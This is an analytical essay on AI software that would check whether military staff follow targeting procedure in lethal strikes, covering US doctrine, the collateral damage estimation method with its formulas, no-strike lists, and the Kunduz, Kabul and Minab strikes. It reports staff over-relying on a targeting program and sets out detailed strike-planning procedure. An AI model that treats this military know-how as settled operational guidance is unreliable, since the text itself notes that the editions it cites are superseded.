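# AI systems that check whether humans follow procedure in decisions to use lethal force

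## What an AI monitor of a strike decision would check

An AI monitor of a strike decision is software that compares what people do in the lead-up to an attack, and in carrying it out, with a stated rule or procedure. It checks people from the analyst who identifies a building to the commander who approves the attack and the crew that fires. Most writing on military AI is about the reverse, people supervising machines. How useful a monitor could be depends on what the procedures require and how much of what people do is recorded.

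A strike must follow both international humanitarian law, also known as the law of armed conflict, and the attacking force's own rules, which consist of its standing procedures and its orders for the operation. The law's principle of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and on objects that serve the enemy's military action. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires the attacker to take every feasible step to verify the target and limit the harm. Procedural compliance means taking the steps that the force's own rules require, and a strike that complies can still be unlawful.

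### From nomination to firing

Vestner (2024) notes in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* that US and NATO doctrine both divide targeting into six phases. The US version appears in *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), doctrine that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, issue to all the services.

In phase one of a planned strike, the joint force commander, who runs the whole operation, sets objectives, priorities and the criteria for identifying targets. In phase two, analysts from the land, air or sea component nominate a target, such as an ammunition depot, and open an electronic folder on it. Intelligence agencies may then vet the nomination by commenting on whether the building is what the analysts believe it is. Vetting is optional, and the commander may go ahead whatever the agencies say. A validation board or similar body then confirms that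 the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. It puts the depot on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if some ways of attacking it are off limits. The components pick targets from these lists for a set period, staff merge the picks into one ranked list, and the joint force commander approves it.

In phase three, specialists match a weapon to the target and trained analysts estimate the civilian harm. Component commanders assign forces in phase four. In phase five, the unit plans the mission and the crew flies it. The result is assessed in phase six. A military lawyer advises the commander and staff but does not decide. If the likely civilian harm or political damage passes a threshold in the orders, the Secretary of Defense or the President must approve the target.

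Software that checks whether people followed this process can't treat every departure from it as an error. The phases may overlap, so an unusual order of events doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also let a commander depart from the doctrine when the commander judges that exceptional circumstances call for it.

In an urgent strike, all of this happens faster. US forces call this dynamic targeting, and it deals with unscheduled targets, usually within the current 24 hours. The steps are find (sensors pick up a possible target), fix (staff establish where and what it is), track (they keep it in view), target (someone chooses a weapon and obtains approval), engage (the crew fires) and assess (staff examine the result). The orders for the operation determine which officer approves the strike. The same intelligence standards apply in principle, though the Joint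 Chiefs accept that staff may know less about the target when the crew fires. ALSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022) contains the services' detailed procedures, but its distribution is restricted, so outsiders can see only the outline.

Who estimates civilian harm also depends on how much time there is. For a planned strike, a certified analyst in an operations centre prepares the estimate. When time is short, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) allows an air controller on the ground, a forward observer or the aircrew to make a "field" estimate, typically by voice. The Joint Chiefs describe this as a degraded mode that can add risk. They want the estimate documented for later review and at least one certified analyst in the chain that approves the strike.

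### The rules that operators must follow

Rules of engagement are a military's orders on when, where and against whom its members may use force. In US practice, they also set who may approve a strike at a given level of expected civilian harm. *Rules of Engagement as Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (Vestner, 2024) recommends them for regulating military AI because they are specific and concrete yet flexible. Specific and concrete orders would also suit a monitor, though flexibility makes them harder to turn into code.

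Positive identification is the required level of certainty that a target is what the force believes it to be. It can rest on what an observer sees, on electronic signals or on biometric data. US staff must establish it while they develop the target and again before the attack. Allies differ on when it is required. In a reservation to the alliance's targeting doctrine, recorded by NATO (2016), Italy ties identification during the execution phase to dynamic targeting alone, at the "fix" step. According to feedback from operations, cited in a footnote to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2015 instruction, most collateral damage incidents come from misidentified targets.

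The no-strike list is a database of places that a force may not attack without special review. The more sensitive of the two US categories includes hospitals, schools, places of worship, embassies, refugee camps and dams. The less sensitive one includes housing, markets, power supply and food stores. Each regional commander approves the list for their region, and staff must check every target against the latest version before an attack.

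A school on the no-strike list loses its protection if the enemy uses it to store weapons, and the regional commander or a delegate may then remove it from the list. Its database record keeps the old no-strike code beside a new hostile one, so a program that searched only for the no-strike code would raise an alarm about a building already cleared for attack. Staff may also strike a listed site without the paperwork if intelligence confirms its military use and time is short, or if troops are taking fire from it. The Defense Intelligence Agency has to check the data for errors, including coordinates that mark a city centre instead of a building, sites listed under several names, and wrong category codes.

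Collateral damage estimation is the procedure for predicting civilian harm from a planned strike and deciding who must approve the strike. The US method is public in enough detail to follow step by step.

### The estimate, level by level

The text below is from the 2015 edition, which is no longer in force, and details will have changed since. A course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) cites a July 2024 edition, and Defense Daily described an edition between the two as classified.

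Analysts start with five questions. Has someone positively identified the target? Are there protected people or objects within range of the weapon's effects? Could a different weapon or method spare them and still achieve the attack's purpose? If not, how many civilians will the attack probably kill or injure? Is that harm excessive compared with the advantage the attack would gain, or should the next level of command make the decision?

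To answer the middle three, analysts draw a hazard area around the target and look for civilian objects inside it. The size of the area depends on a radius for the weapon, which combines the reach of its effects with its likely error:

total error = √(delivery error² + target location error²)

Each of the two errors is the radius within which the true value falls 90 per cent of the time. If the hazard area contains no civilian objects, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. If it contains any, the estimate is "high" and the analyst moves to the next level, where tighter limits on the weapon shrink the area.

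Level 1 uses one very large radius that covers almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory. At this level, the analyst also confirms identification and legal authority, checks whether the target also has a civilian use, and looks for chemical or flood hazards. A target rated low at this level carries no restrictions on how to attack it.

Level 2 limits the attack to precision-guided weapons. Level 3 specifies the warhead and fuse. At each of the first three levels, the acceptable risk is a probability below 10 per cent that a person standing unprotected on open, rolling ground in a summer-weight uniform would be seriously wounded.

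At Level 4, guided bombs must now explode underground or inside the target building, which absorbs the fragments, and the analyst assumes that nearby civilians are indoors. The limit becomes less than 1 per cent structural damage to neighbouring buildings. If people are likely to be outdoors, such as in a market, the case goes to Level 5.

Level 5 produces a number of casualties. It is compulsory for targets with a civilian use, for involuntary human shields, and for chemical or environmental hazards that no change of weapon can remove. For each building or open space in the hazard area the analyst computes:

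casualties = (affected square feet ÷ 1,000) × (people per 1,000 square feet) × casualty factor

The number of people per 1,000 square feet comes from a regional table, with separate values for day, night and special events. A building's casualty factor is either 1.0, if any part of it lies in the inner half of the weapon's radius, or 0.25, if only the outer half reaches it.

Suppose a house has 1,500 square feet of floor and the hazard area covers a quarter of it, or 375 square feet, and the table gives 16 people per 1,000 square feet at night and 4 by day. With a factor of 1.0, the estimate is 6 casualties at night and 1.5 by day, which the analyst rounds up to 2. Under the 2015 method, the analyst then compared these figures with a casualty cutoff value in the rules of engagement. With a cutoff of 3, the strike would be rated "low" with the restriction "day attack only". If every figure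 exceeded the cutoff, the estimate was "high" and the decision went to the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they had delegated it. If a small shift in a line on the map put the same quarter of the house in the outer half of the radius, the night estimate would drop from 6 to 2, and the crew could attack at any hour.

US doctrine dropped the cutoff in 2018, according to Defense Daily. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told the outlet that such a number forces commanders to discuss which civilian losses are acceptable. The Pentagon says its estimation process is rigorous and regularly updated. A cutoff is one of the easiest parts of the process for a software monitor to enforce. Without one, the programmer must find some other limit in the orders for the operation.

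The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that the method does not account for people whose presence staff cannot predict with reasonable certainty, such as pedestrians and people in passing cars. It also excludes weapon malfunctions, unknown delivery errors and secondary explosions, such as when a bomb sets off stored ammunition. Forces need not use it for direct fire from tanks, or from aircraft guns of up to 105 millimetres. Even at Level 4, the method does not characterise debris thrown by the blast, although forces have seen it injure civilians. The Joint Chiefs warn commanders never to treat the Level 5 figure as a precise count. Defense Daily quoted an argument for recalibrating the model because it may overestimate harm in some cases and underestimate it in others.

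A monitor that checked every line of the worksheet would have confirmed the arithmetic, but it would not have detected the family walking down the road.

### What data can settle

Some steps leave a record that software can compare with a rule. For others the record shows only that a person gave an answer.

| Step | What software can read from data | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Whether the board approved the target | Whether the object really serves the enemy's military action |
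| Positive identification | Who declared it, when, and from which sources | Whether the thing on the screen is the thing in the folder |
| No-strike check | Whether the aimpoint or hazard area touches a listed site, and how old the list is | Whether a listed site has lost its protection, and what the unlisted buildings are |
| Imagery | The date of the picture | Whether the area has changed since |
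| Damage estimate | Whether the analyst holds a certificate, used the right radius and multiplied correctly | How many people are in the building, and what its walls can withstand |
| Approval | Whether the person who approved had the authority | Whether to send a borderline case higher |
| Precaution | Whether staff listed other weapons or times | Whether an alternative was feasible |
| Proportionality | Whether the commander recorded a conclusion | Whether the expected harm is excessive |

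The imagery rule shows how the wording of a procedure affects whether software can check a step. The 2009 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* required pictures less than 90 days old, or less than 180 if nothing suggested a change in the area. Whether anything suggested a change is a matter of opinion. For the longer limit, the 2015 edition also requires a waiver from the joint force commander or a formally designated representative, which software can look for.

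Identification is difficult to check. If misidentification causes most collateral damage incidents, the most harmful error occurs in a step for which the data show only a declaration and a time. The estimation analyst also has to confirm that someone has identified the target, but is not responsible for identifying it. A monitor that read only the declaration would repeat the analyst's check faster and miss the same errors. To do better, it would have to examine the video or the intelligence itself and assess the target's identity independently. That is a different and harder task, in which the monitor would miss some real errors and raise false alarms about some sound decisions.

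A similar limit applies to the no-strike list. If a clinic is missing from the list, the planner and the monitor will both fail to find it because they rely on the same faulty source, which is a shared-cause failure. The US method partly remedies this by requiring analysts to also search the imagery for protected objects missing from the list. A monitor would need a similar check.

Proportionality is hard for a monitor to check for another reason. Vestner points out that much of the law of targeting is open to interpretation and depends on what a "reasonable commander" would do, but software needs parameters, so someone has to convert qualitative judgements into quantities. The law sets no fixed number of expected deaths, such as ten, above which a programmer could tell the monitor to object. The permissible harm depends on the military advantage, which is far greater for destroying a missile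 about to launch than for destroying a parked lorry.

When a strike is urgent, even the steps that an AI monitor can normally read are harder to check. For example, if an observer gives an estimate over the radio, the monitor cannot use it until someone transcribes it.

### Monitors and their four powers

Ordinary programming can do much of what the table's middle column requires, such as looking up a coordinate, comparing two dates, or matching a name with a list of authorities. US forces have had approved software for drawing hazard areas since at least the 2009 edition. Modern AI is needed when the evidence is speech, chat messages, free text or video, and when a rule written in prose has to be applied to a situation its drafters did not foresee.

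Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that debates about "military AI" go wrong by grouping different systems together, since a criticism of one type often does not apply to another. They discuss separately the decision-support systems that process intelligence or nominate targets, autonomous weapons, and software for bureaucratic military work. A monitor does not fit neatly into any of these groups. A nomination system examines the enemy and proposes targets, while a monitor examines the force's own staff and reports whether they took or missed a step. The two can share technology. Palantir, a US software company, advertises that its MetaConstellation platform can notify users when rules they have defined are triggered. Such a feature helps to find targets when the rules concern enemy vehicles, but it would be a monitor if they concerned the staff's own approvals.

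In human oversight of autonomous weapons, a machine selects or engages a target, and the question is whether a person can understand and stop it. With a monitor, the person acts and the machine checks, so the objection to letting machines decide whom to kill does not directly apply. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output or silence despite other evidence, is still a concern. With a system that nominates targets, the danger lies mainly in the output, but with a monitor the silence matters more, because an officer with doubts may take the lack of a warning as clearance. People can even rely on a check that does not exist, and what staff expected of one is part of the story of the 2026 strike at Minab, in Iran.

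A monitor can have any of four powers. If an aimpoint falls inside the outline of a listed hospital, a monitor that can record logs the fact for investigators or trainers to find later. One that can warn alerts someone before the crew fires, but that person may ignore the alert. One that can hold stops the strike until a named person overrides the hold. One that can veto stops the strike and nobody can override it, which is close to what the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed for armed robots.

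Under existing procedure, people already record, warn and delay. Staff document their collateral damage estimates, and intelligence agencies that vet a target can warn the commander but cannot stop the strike. If the estimate is "high", the strike must wait until a senior official approves it. A veto would be new, since even the no-strike list has a named officer who can take a building off it.

The stronger powers also conflict with the present rules. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that the estimation method should not be the "sole justification to impede or delay fires" on a legal military target, and that it does not limit self-defence. A monitor that held a strike only because the estimate was high could breach the instruction it was meant to enforce, unless the orders for the operation required a pause. A missing identification is a much better reason for a hold, because the same instruction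 already requires the analyst to stop there.

### Compliant but unlawful, lawful but non-compliant

A record showing that staff followed procedure is weak evidence that a strike was lawful, as a hypothetical case illustrates. An enemy courier leaves his motorcycle every night against the wall of a family's house. The motorcycle carries military messages, so it is a lawful target. The staff identify it correctly, check the current no-strike list, use recent imagery and choose the smallest suitable bomb. They estimate four civilian casualties, which is below the limit of five in their orders, and the colonel who approves the strike has the authority to do so. When asked whether the harm is excessive, she records that it is not.

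Every step of the procedure is there, so a monitor that checks only procedure would not have flagged the strike. The strike was still unlawful, for two reasons. Four deaths were grossly excessive for a short delay in the enemy's post, since the courier has other motorcycles. The colonel also failed to take a feasible precaution, which was to wait until morning, when the courier rides this motorcycle along an empty road and a crew could hit it without endangering anyone. The limit of five determined who could approve the attack, not whether five deaths, or four, were acceptable for this target.

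In the other invented case, a disused pumping station is on the no-strike list at an allied government's request. Enemy soldiers move a rocket launcher inside. The launcher has broken down and will stay for a week, so a strike isn't urgent. Drone crews watch the site for two days and see no civilians within a kilometre. The procedure clearly requires the regional commander to take the station off the list before a strike, but the crew destroys the launcher without anyone asking the commander to do so.

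That strike broke the force's rules but was lawful, because the target was military, the attackers expected no civilian harm, and they took care to verify both points. According to a reservation recorded by NATO, some entries are on a no-strike list for policy reasons, so attacking a listed site does not always violate the law. A monitor would have been right to warn the crew that the strike broke procedure. If it had warned of an "unlawful target", it would have been wrong, and the crew would have had some reason to doubt its next warning.

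## Kunduz 2015 and Kabul 2021: which errors a check could have caught

In the early hours of 3 October 2015, a US gunship fired for about half an hour on a hospital in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, that was on the US no-strike list. On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul after analysts had followed one man's car for eight hours. US investigators concluded both times that those who carried out the strike believed they had the right target. A program that compared the building's coordinates with the no-strike list could have shown them that they were wrong in Kunduz, but there was no list to compare the car with in Kabul.

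### Kunduz: a hospital 400 metres from the target

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) ran the hospital as a trauma centre. Taliban fighters had overrun the city a few days earlier, and US special operations troops were helping Afghan forces retake it. General John Campbell, then the US commander in Afghanistan, announced the findings of a US military inquiry in *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation* (2015). U.S. Central Command, which ran US operations in the region, added some details in *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* (2016).

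On the evening of 2 October, Afghan special forces told the US ground force commander that they planned a clearing operation that night. One of the sites was a former intelligence headquarters that they believed the Taliban held. They asked for air support and the commander agreed. He stayed in a police compound, where he couldn't see the headquarters or the hospital.

The support came from an AC-130U, a large propeller aircraft whose guns fire sideways while it circles. The crew had taken off in a hurry, without the usual briefing or the no-strike information that would have shown them the hospital. In flight, the aircraft's electronics failed, so the crew could no longer send video or exchange electronic messages with headquarters and had only voice radio. They also believed someone had fired a missile at them, and moved to an orbit about eight miles from the area, where their sensors were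 less accurate.

The Afghans had supplied the right coordinates for the intelligence headquarters, but when the crew entered them from that distance, the sensors pointed at an open field more than 300 metres from the building. The crew looked for a large building nearby that matched the Afghans' description and settled on the hospital. When the aircraft moved closer, the same coordinates pointed the sensors at the correct building, which was good reason to doubt their choice. But after further communication between the ground force commander and his air controller, who directs aircraft for the troops, the crew turned the weapons back to the hospital, although they had seen no hostile activity there. Campbell said that they had fixed on the physical description and were no longer relying on the coordinates.

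About a minute before firing, the crew told their headquarters at Bagram, the main US air base in the country, that they were about to attack, and gave the building's coordinates. These were the hospital's coordinates, which MSF had sent to several US officials and staff had entered correctly in the no-strike database. The headquarters had access to the database, but nobody there noticed the match. Campbell attributed this partly to the missing video and messages, and partly to a belief at headquarters that the troops on the ground needed immediate fire support for their own protection.

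The crew opened fire at about 2:08 a.m. From about 2:19, staff of Doctors Without Borders (MSF) told US officials that the hospital was under attack. The warning had to pass through several levels of command, and at first nobody was sure who was firing. According to U.S. Central Command, the ground force commander realized what was happening and stopped the strike at about 2:38. Campbell had said earlier that commanders realized the mistake at 2:37, after the gunship had already stopped firing, which would mean the calls did not end the strike. MSF counts 42 people killed, including 14 of its staff.

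Campbell said that neither the people who requested the strike nor the crew took appropriate steps to verify that the building was a military target. That was a failure of positive identification and, in legal terms, of precaution. U.S. Central Command writes that "certain personnel" failed to comply with the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, and that the response to MSF's calls was inadequate. The investigators identified 16 service members, including a general, whose conduct might warrant discipline. Senior commanders chose reprimands, retraining and removal from command rather than criminal charges.

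U.S. Central Command did not call the Kunduz attack a war crime because, it said, the label usually applies to intentional acts. The Intercept (2016) noted that some interpretations of international law conflict with this view. The dispute matters a great deal for punishment, but it has little bearing on a monitoring program, which can compare coordinates without information about anyone's intent.

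### Where a monitor could have stepped in

The investigators' account contains five moments at which software could have found something wrong.

| Decision point | Data a monitor could read | Useful power | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crew takes off without the no-strike information | Whether the current list is on board | Hold | The crew has the hospital's location, but may not look it up |
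| The coordinates lead to a field and the crew picks a nearby building | Distance between the coordinates supplied and the aimpoint | Warn | The crew learns that the building is hundreds of metres from where it should be |
| The coordinates now match another building, but the crew returns to the hospital | The same distance, measured from closer in | Hold | The crew and the ground force commander have to settle which building they mean |
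| The crew reports its target to headquarters | The reported coordinates and the no-strike list | Warn or hold | Headquarters learns that the target is a hospital |
| MSF calls to say that it is under attack | The hospital's location and the gunship's reported target | Warn | Headquarters knows at once who is firing, and could stop the attack over a quarter of an hour sooner |

Headquarters already had the intelligence to save the hospital if someone had looked up the coordinates the crew had just sent. A program can do that in well under a second. But because the crew gave the coordinates by voice, an officer would have had to type them in, read the result and call the aircraft back. One minute is little time for those steps. Still, the attack lasted half an hour, so a warning three minutes late would have spared the hospital most of it.

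A warning that the building was a hospital would probably have ended the attack, because nobody in the chain knew that it was one and nobody had decided to hit one. But the headquarters thought that troops were in danger, so an officer might have dismissed the alert under the exception for listed sites from which troops are taking fire. A hold would also have guarded against an officer being too busy to notice the alert. A veto would have added very little in Kunduz, and in another battle it could stop troops from defending themselves against fire from a listed building.

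The faults that misled the crew could also have disabled the monitor. A monitor at headquarters that took its data directly from the aircraft would have received nothing after the electronics failed. A monitor on board would have had no no-strike list to search, because the crew had left without it. A check before take-off is more reliable, since ground staff can still supply a missing file. But the monitor on board would then have to compare the target with the list automatically, because a crew that is sure of its target has no reason to open the list.

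A monitor that checked only the collateral damage estimate would not have helped at Kunduz, because the gunship's weapons were small enough to be exempt from that estimate.

Because the list also covers housing and markets, a program that flagged every listed object near the aimpoint would raise an alarm for almost any strike in a city, and crews would learn to ignore it. A rule limited to aimpoints inside hospitals and similarly sensitive sites would have caught the Kunduz error with far fewer false alarms.

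### Kabul: eight hours behind the wrong car

The Kabul strike took place during the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, three days after a suicide bomber at the airport killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghans. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) reports that officials had intelligence that another attack on the airport would involve a white Toyota Corolla, and that analysts then saw a white Corolla stop at what they believed was an Islamic State compound.

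The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker. A strike cell, the team that watches a target and directs the attack, tracked him around the city from a base in Qatar. Khan, who obtained a partly redacted military investigation of the strike, reports that the analysts assumed a package in the car contained explosives because of its size and how carefully people handled it. They also read Ahmadi's "erratic route" as an attempt to avoid surveillance. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* lists the ordinary behavior that made up the supposed evidence: a man drove a very common car, handed over a bag and filled water containers in a place with water shortages.

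General Kenneth McKenzie, the commander of U.S. Central Command, accepted in a briefing that the strike was a mistake (U.S. Central Command, 2021). The team had fired after the car parked, in part to reduce the risk to civilians, but Ahmadi had parked in the courtyard of his family's home. The missile killed three men and seven children. CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* reported that a child was visible in the video two minutes before the launch, but nobody noticed at the time.

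The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, led a second investigation, and his team interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved in the strike. His report is classified, but the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) gives the main conclusions. Said found no violation of law, including the law of war. He attributed the deaths to execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, and judged the use of the rules of engagement understandable given what the strike team knew and the threat it perceived. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes him describing an "aggregate process breakdown".

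The warning may have been sound. According to Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*, Said attributed the error to how the strike cell interpreted the intelligence, which it linked to the wrong house and car. The Intercept (2021) reported that he also said US forces never tracked the Corolla they should have been following.

### How ambiguous evidence adds up

Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Some invented numbers show how it could turn a weak suspicion into near certainty. Suppose there are 10,000 white Corollas in Kabul and one carries a bomb. The bomber is sure to stop at the suspect house, and one innocent driver in 200 stops there by chance. About 50 innocent Corollas will then stop at the house along with the bomber's, so each has roughly a 2 per cent chance of carrying the bomb.

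The analysts then see three ambiguous things: a package, a strange route and some containers. Each should change the odds by this rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing it if guilty ÷ chance of seeing it if innocent)

If each of the three recorded facts is twice as likely with a bomber as with an innocent driver, and the three are independent, the odds rise from 1:50 to 8:50, a probability of about 14 per cent. If analysts who already believe in the threat treat each fact as ten times as likely, the odds rise to 1,000:50, or about 95 per cent. The video and the recorded facts are the same in both cases, so a monitor that checked only whether analysts had logged their evidence would find nothing wrong in either.

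The real strike cell had more intelligence than this example includes. But the error Said described was of this type, and it is hard to name a procedural rule that would have exposed it at the start. The file would have shown a warning about a white Corolla, a white Corolla at a suspect address, and hours of observation. The power to hold or veto the strike would not have helped a monitor that had no grounds to use it. To intervene during those eight hours, the software would have had to test the interpretation itself, for example by estimating how many other cars in Kabul would have fitted the evidence equally well.

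A monitor could have done more in the last two minutes, because the video showed a child in a courtyard where the team believed there were none. If the approval depended on no children being present, a program that detected people in the video could have warned the team that this assumption was wrong. Said told reporters that the child was easy to miss for anyone not looking for one. That is a reason to use a program that checks the video continuously, although it would also mistake some shadows and adults for children.

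A hold at that point would have given the team time to look again, but a long one could have led to many deaths if the car was, as the strike cell thought, a bomb on its way to a crowded airport. The car was parked, however, so a pause of a minute or two to replay the video would have added little risk. A veto would have been hard to defend, because the law doesn't forbid every attack that endangers a child, and a program can't weigh that danger against a bomb that may not exist.

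A monitor's record could have shortened the period in which the military defended the strike, though it would not have saved Ahmadi's family. The U.S. Department of Defense concedes that its quick initial reviews did not assess all the facts and that its first public statements were inaccurate. On 10 September, The New York Times published a visual investigation that concluded the dead were civilians (Human Rights Watch, 2021). McKenzie acknowledged the mistake a week later. A monitor that kept the video, the messages and the reasons for each judgement together would have given the first reviewers most of what they needed.

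### Did Kabul follow the rules?

US commanders found violations of the law in the Kunduz strike, while the inspector general found none in the Kabul strike, which rested on a false belief. It is less clear whether anyone in Kabul broke procedure. The terms "execution errors" and "communication breakdowns" suggest that some people there did their jobs badly, and the inspector general recommended a review of how staff check for civilians before a strike. Because his report is classified, outsiders can't tell whether anyone skipped a required step.

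The Kunduz crew also acted on a false belief. They thought the hospital was a Taliban position, and continued to think so when the coordinates contradicted it. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, attributes both strikes to confirmation bias. A lookup could have caught the error in Kunduz only because the hospital was on a no-strike list. If the crew had instead picked an unlisted workshop 400 metres from the intended target, the intelligence headquarters, a check could have caught the error only by comparing the aimpoint with the coordinates.

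That comparison of coordinates therefore deserves more attention, relative to the no-strike list, than it usually gets. It works for any building, even if a charity never sent in its location or staff let the list go out of date, but someone must have supplied correct coordinates for the intended target. It would not have helped in Kabul, because the missile hit the car that the strike cell meant to hit.

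### The dissenting reviewer

Said recommended procedures to reduce the risk of confirmation bias, better sharing of information about the whole mission during a strike, and a review of the checks for civilians. To counter the bias, he proposed red-teaming, which here means assigning someone in the strike cell to argue against the prevailing view. Just Security called it hard to imagine how the military had not introduced such a basic safeguard long before.

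The Kabul strike cell followed Ahmadi for eight hours, which was plenty of time for a colleague to ask what the containers would look like if they held water. The U.S. Department of Defense stresses that the cell, unlike the investigators, could not study the evidence at leisure. Analysts of drone warfare cited by The Intercept similarly say that crews often have time to study a person's routine over an extended period, and eight hours was too short for that. In Kunduz, the crew gave headquarters a minute's notice, so a debate about the evidence would have been impossible and a lookup was the right tool.

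A reviewer who sat through the same briefing may share the team's belief, which would be a psychological form of shared-cause failure. The force could reduce that risk by showing the reviewer the video before the threat report and asking what the driver is doing. A language model could also help by listing innocent explanations for each observation or pointing out that the case rests on a single report. The reviewer and the model would each be giving a second opinion on the evidence, and either could be wrong. A team that hears an objection to every strike may also come to treat objections as routine.

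A compliance monitor would have a smaller role. Once the force's procedure requires a dissenting reviewer, software can hold the launch until the reviewer has entered an opinion. It can also record when the reviewer first saw the evidence and whether anyone answered the objections. These checks don't guarantee a good challenge, because a tired reviewer can type "no objection" after ten seconds and still satisfy the rule.

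Such a rule also lasts only as long as the institution supports it. In December 2021, the military announced that it would not hold anyone accountable for the deaths in Kabul. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch said that Congress should ask the Pentagon why earlier reviews had not led to concrete change. Crootof reports that in August 2022 the Pentagon published an action plan on civilian harm, which included instructions to use AI tools to reduce the risk, and that it hired about 166 people for the work. The Pentagon later scrapped the policies and eliminated the posts under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

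### How much harm begins with misidentification

Two strikes can't show how often either kind of error occurs. Crootof cites experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents and found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. The Joint Chiefs' "most" is a slightly stronger claim. The experts also found that as special operations missions harmed civilians less often, they succeeded more often. That counts against the view that such checks must make a force less effective, although better intelligence could have caused both improvements.

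The figure of one half needs some caution, partly because Crootof does not name the experts, explain how they assigned a cause to each incident, or state how many of the 2,000 incidents took place in Afghanistan. A single strike can also have several causes. In Kabul, the strike cell misidentified the driver and failed to see the children, so a researcher who had to choose one label could reasonably choose either. If the sample came from the military's own files, it would leave out cases in which the military never learned or accepted that it had harmed civilians. In those cases, a false belief probably went uncorrected, so the true share could be higher.

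The best-known research of this kind is by Larry Lewis, who studied civilian casualties in Afghanistan for the US military and later worked at CNA, a research organisation in Virginia. He distinguishes harm to people whom forces mistook for the enemy from harm to people they did not know were there. The distinction is useful for designing a monitor, which would need evidence about who or what the target is to catch the first error and a fresh look at the surroundings to catch the second.

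It would be wrong to conclude that a compliance monitor could prevent half of all incidents, or that it could prevent only the other half. For a no-strike lookup, the share of incidents prevented through misidentification is a product:

share prevented = M × L × D × H

M is the share of incidents that misidentification causes, and L is the fraction of those in which the mistaken target is on the list. D is the fraction of those listed cases in which the monitor receives correct coordinates in time, and H is the fraction of the resulting warnings that people heed. M is 0.5 by the experts' figure. If L were 0.1, and D and H were both 0.8, the lookup would prevent about 3 per cent of all incidents. The values for L, D and H are guesses, and L matters most. It would be high for strikes on large public buildings and close to zero for strikes on cars and people on foot, which no list can cover.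 The data can also be wrong. Crootof suspects that bad data led to the 2026 strike on a school at Minab, in Iran.

Three per cent of incidents could still include some of the worst, because hospitals and schools hold many people. The lookup is also easy to run, and the force already maintains the list. Comparing the supplied coordinates with the aimpoint would catch some cases in which the crew is about to hit the wrong building, and checking for people who have entered the area would address part of the harm to unseen bystanders.

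To catch the remaining errors, software would have to assess identity. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), Lewis and his CNA colleague Andrew Ilachinski proposed several such tools, including one that would alert crews to a possible "miscorrelation", such as losing sight of a suspect's car and then following a similar one. That mistake can kill the wrong person, and a program that tracks vehicles could plausibly catch it. It would not have been enough in Kabul, because the strike cell had the wrong car from the start and the program would have confirmed that it was still the same one.

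## Minab 2026: the check that staff expected and the one added afterwards

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The missiles probably hit the building that planners had selected, which a US database still listed as part of a military site. At Kunduz, by contrast, the crew had fired on a different building from the one they were looking for. The Minab planners had run the target through the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that merges intelligence and helps staff choose targets. According to officials, some staff expected Maven to flag outdated records. It didn't, and it isn't clear that anyone had ever asked Palantir for that function.

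### The strike and its toll

In September 2026, Bloomberg published the fullest account of the planning, based on information from officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises that account. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh school, and some Pentagon staff knew within hours that US forces had fired them.

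Bloomberg's sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't check their account of what happened inside the command, but other evidence supports the basic facts. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out that neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. TribLive reported that Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm and a critic of the Trump administration, had studied satellite images of the school and the naval base beside it. He concluded that every building had taken a "picture perfect" hit, which makes a stray missile unlikely, and that US forces had most likely misidentified the school.

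The death toll is uncertain. Airwars (2026), a research group that tracks civilian harm, identified victims by name and counted at least 157 dead, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The introduction to Mohammadi's *The Children of Minab* (2026) gives 168 dead, 110 of them students. Iranian media reported between 175 and 180 dead, according to Wikipedia's *2026 Minab school attack*. The Airwars count is the best minimum because anyone can check the names, but it leaves out any victims nobody has identified.

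The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump told reporters in March that he thought Iran had done it. The military opened an investigation the same month. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* repeats a CNN report that the Pentagon put off a related intelligence review. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the investigators' report had been nearly complete for months. The Pentagon replied that the incident was still under investigation, and there is no sign that it has released the report since.

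### A correction that never reached the target database

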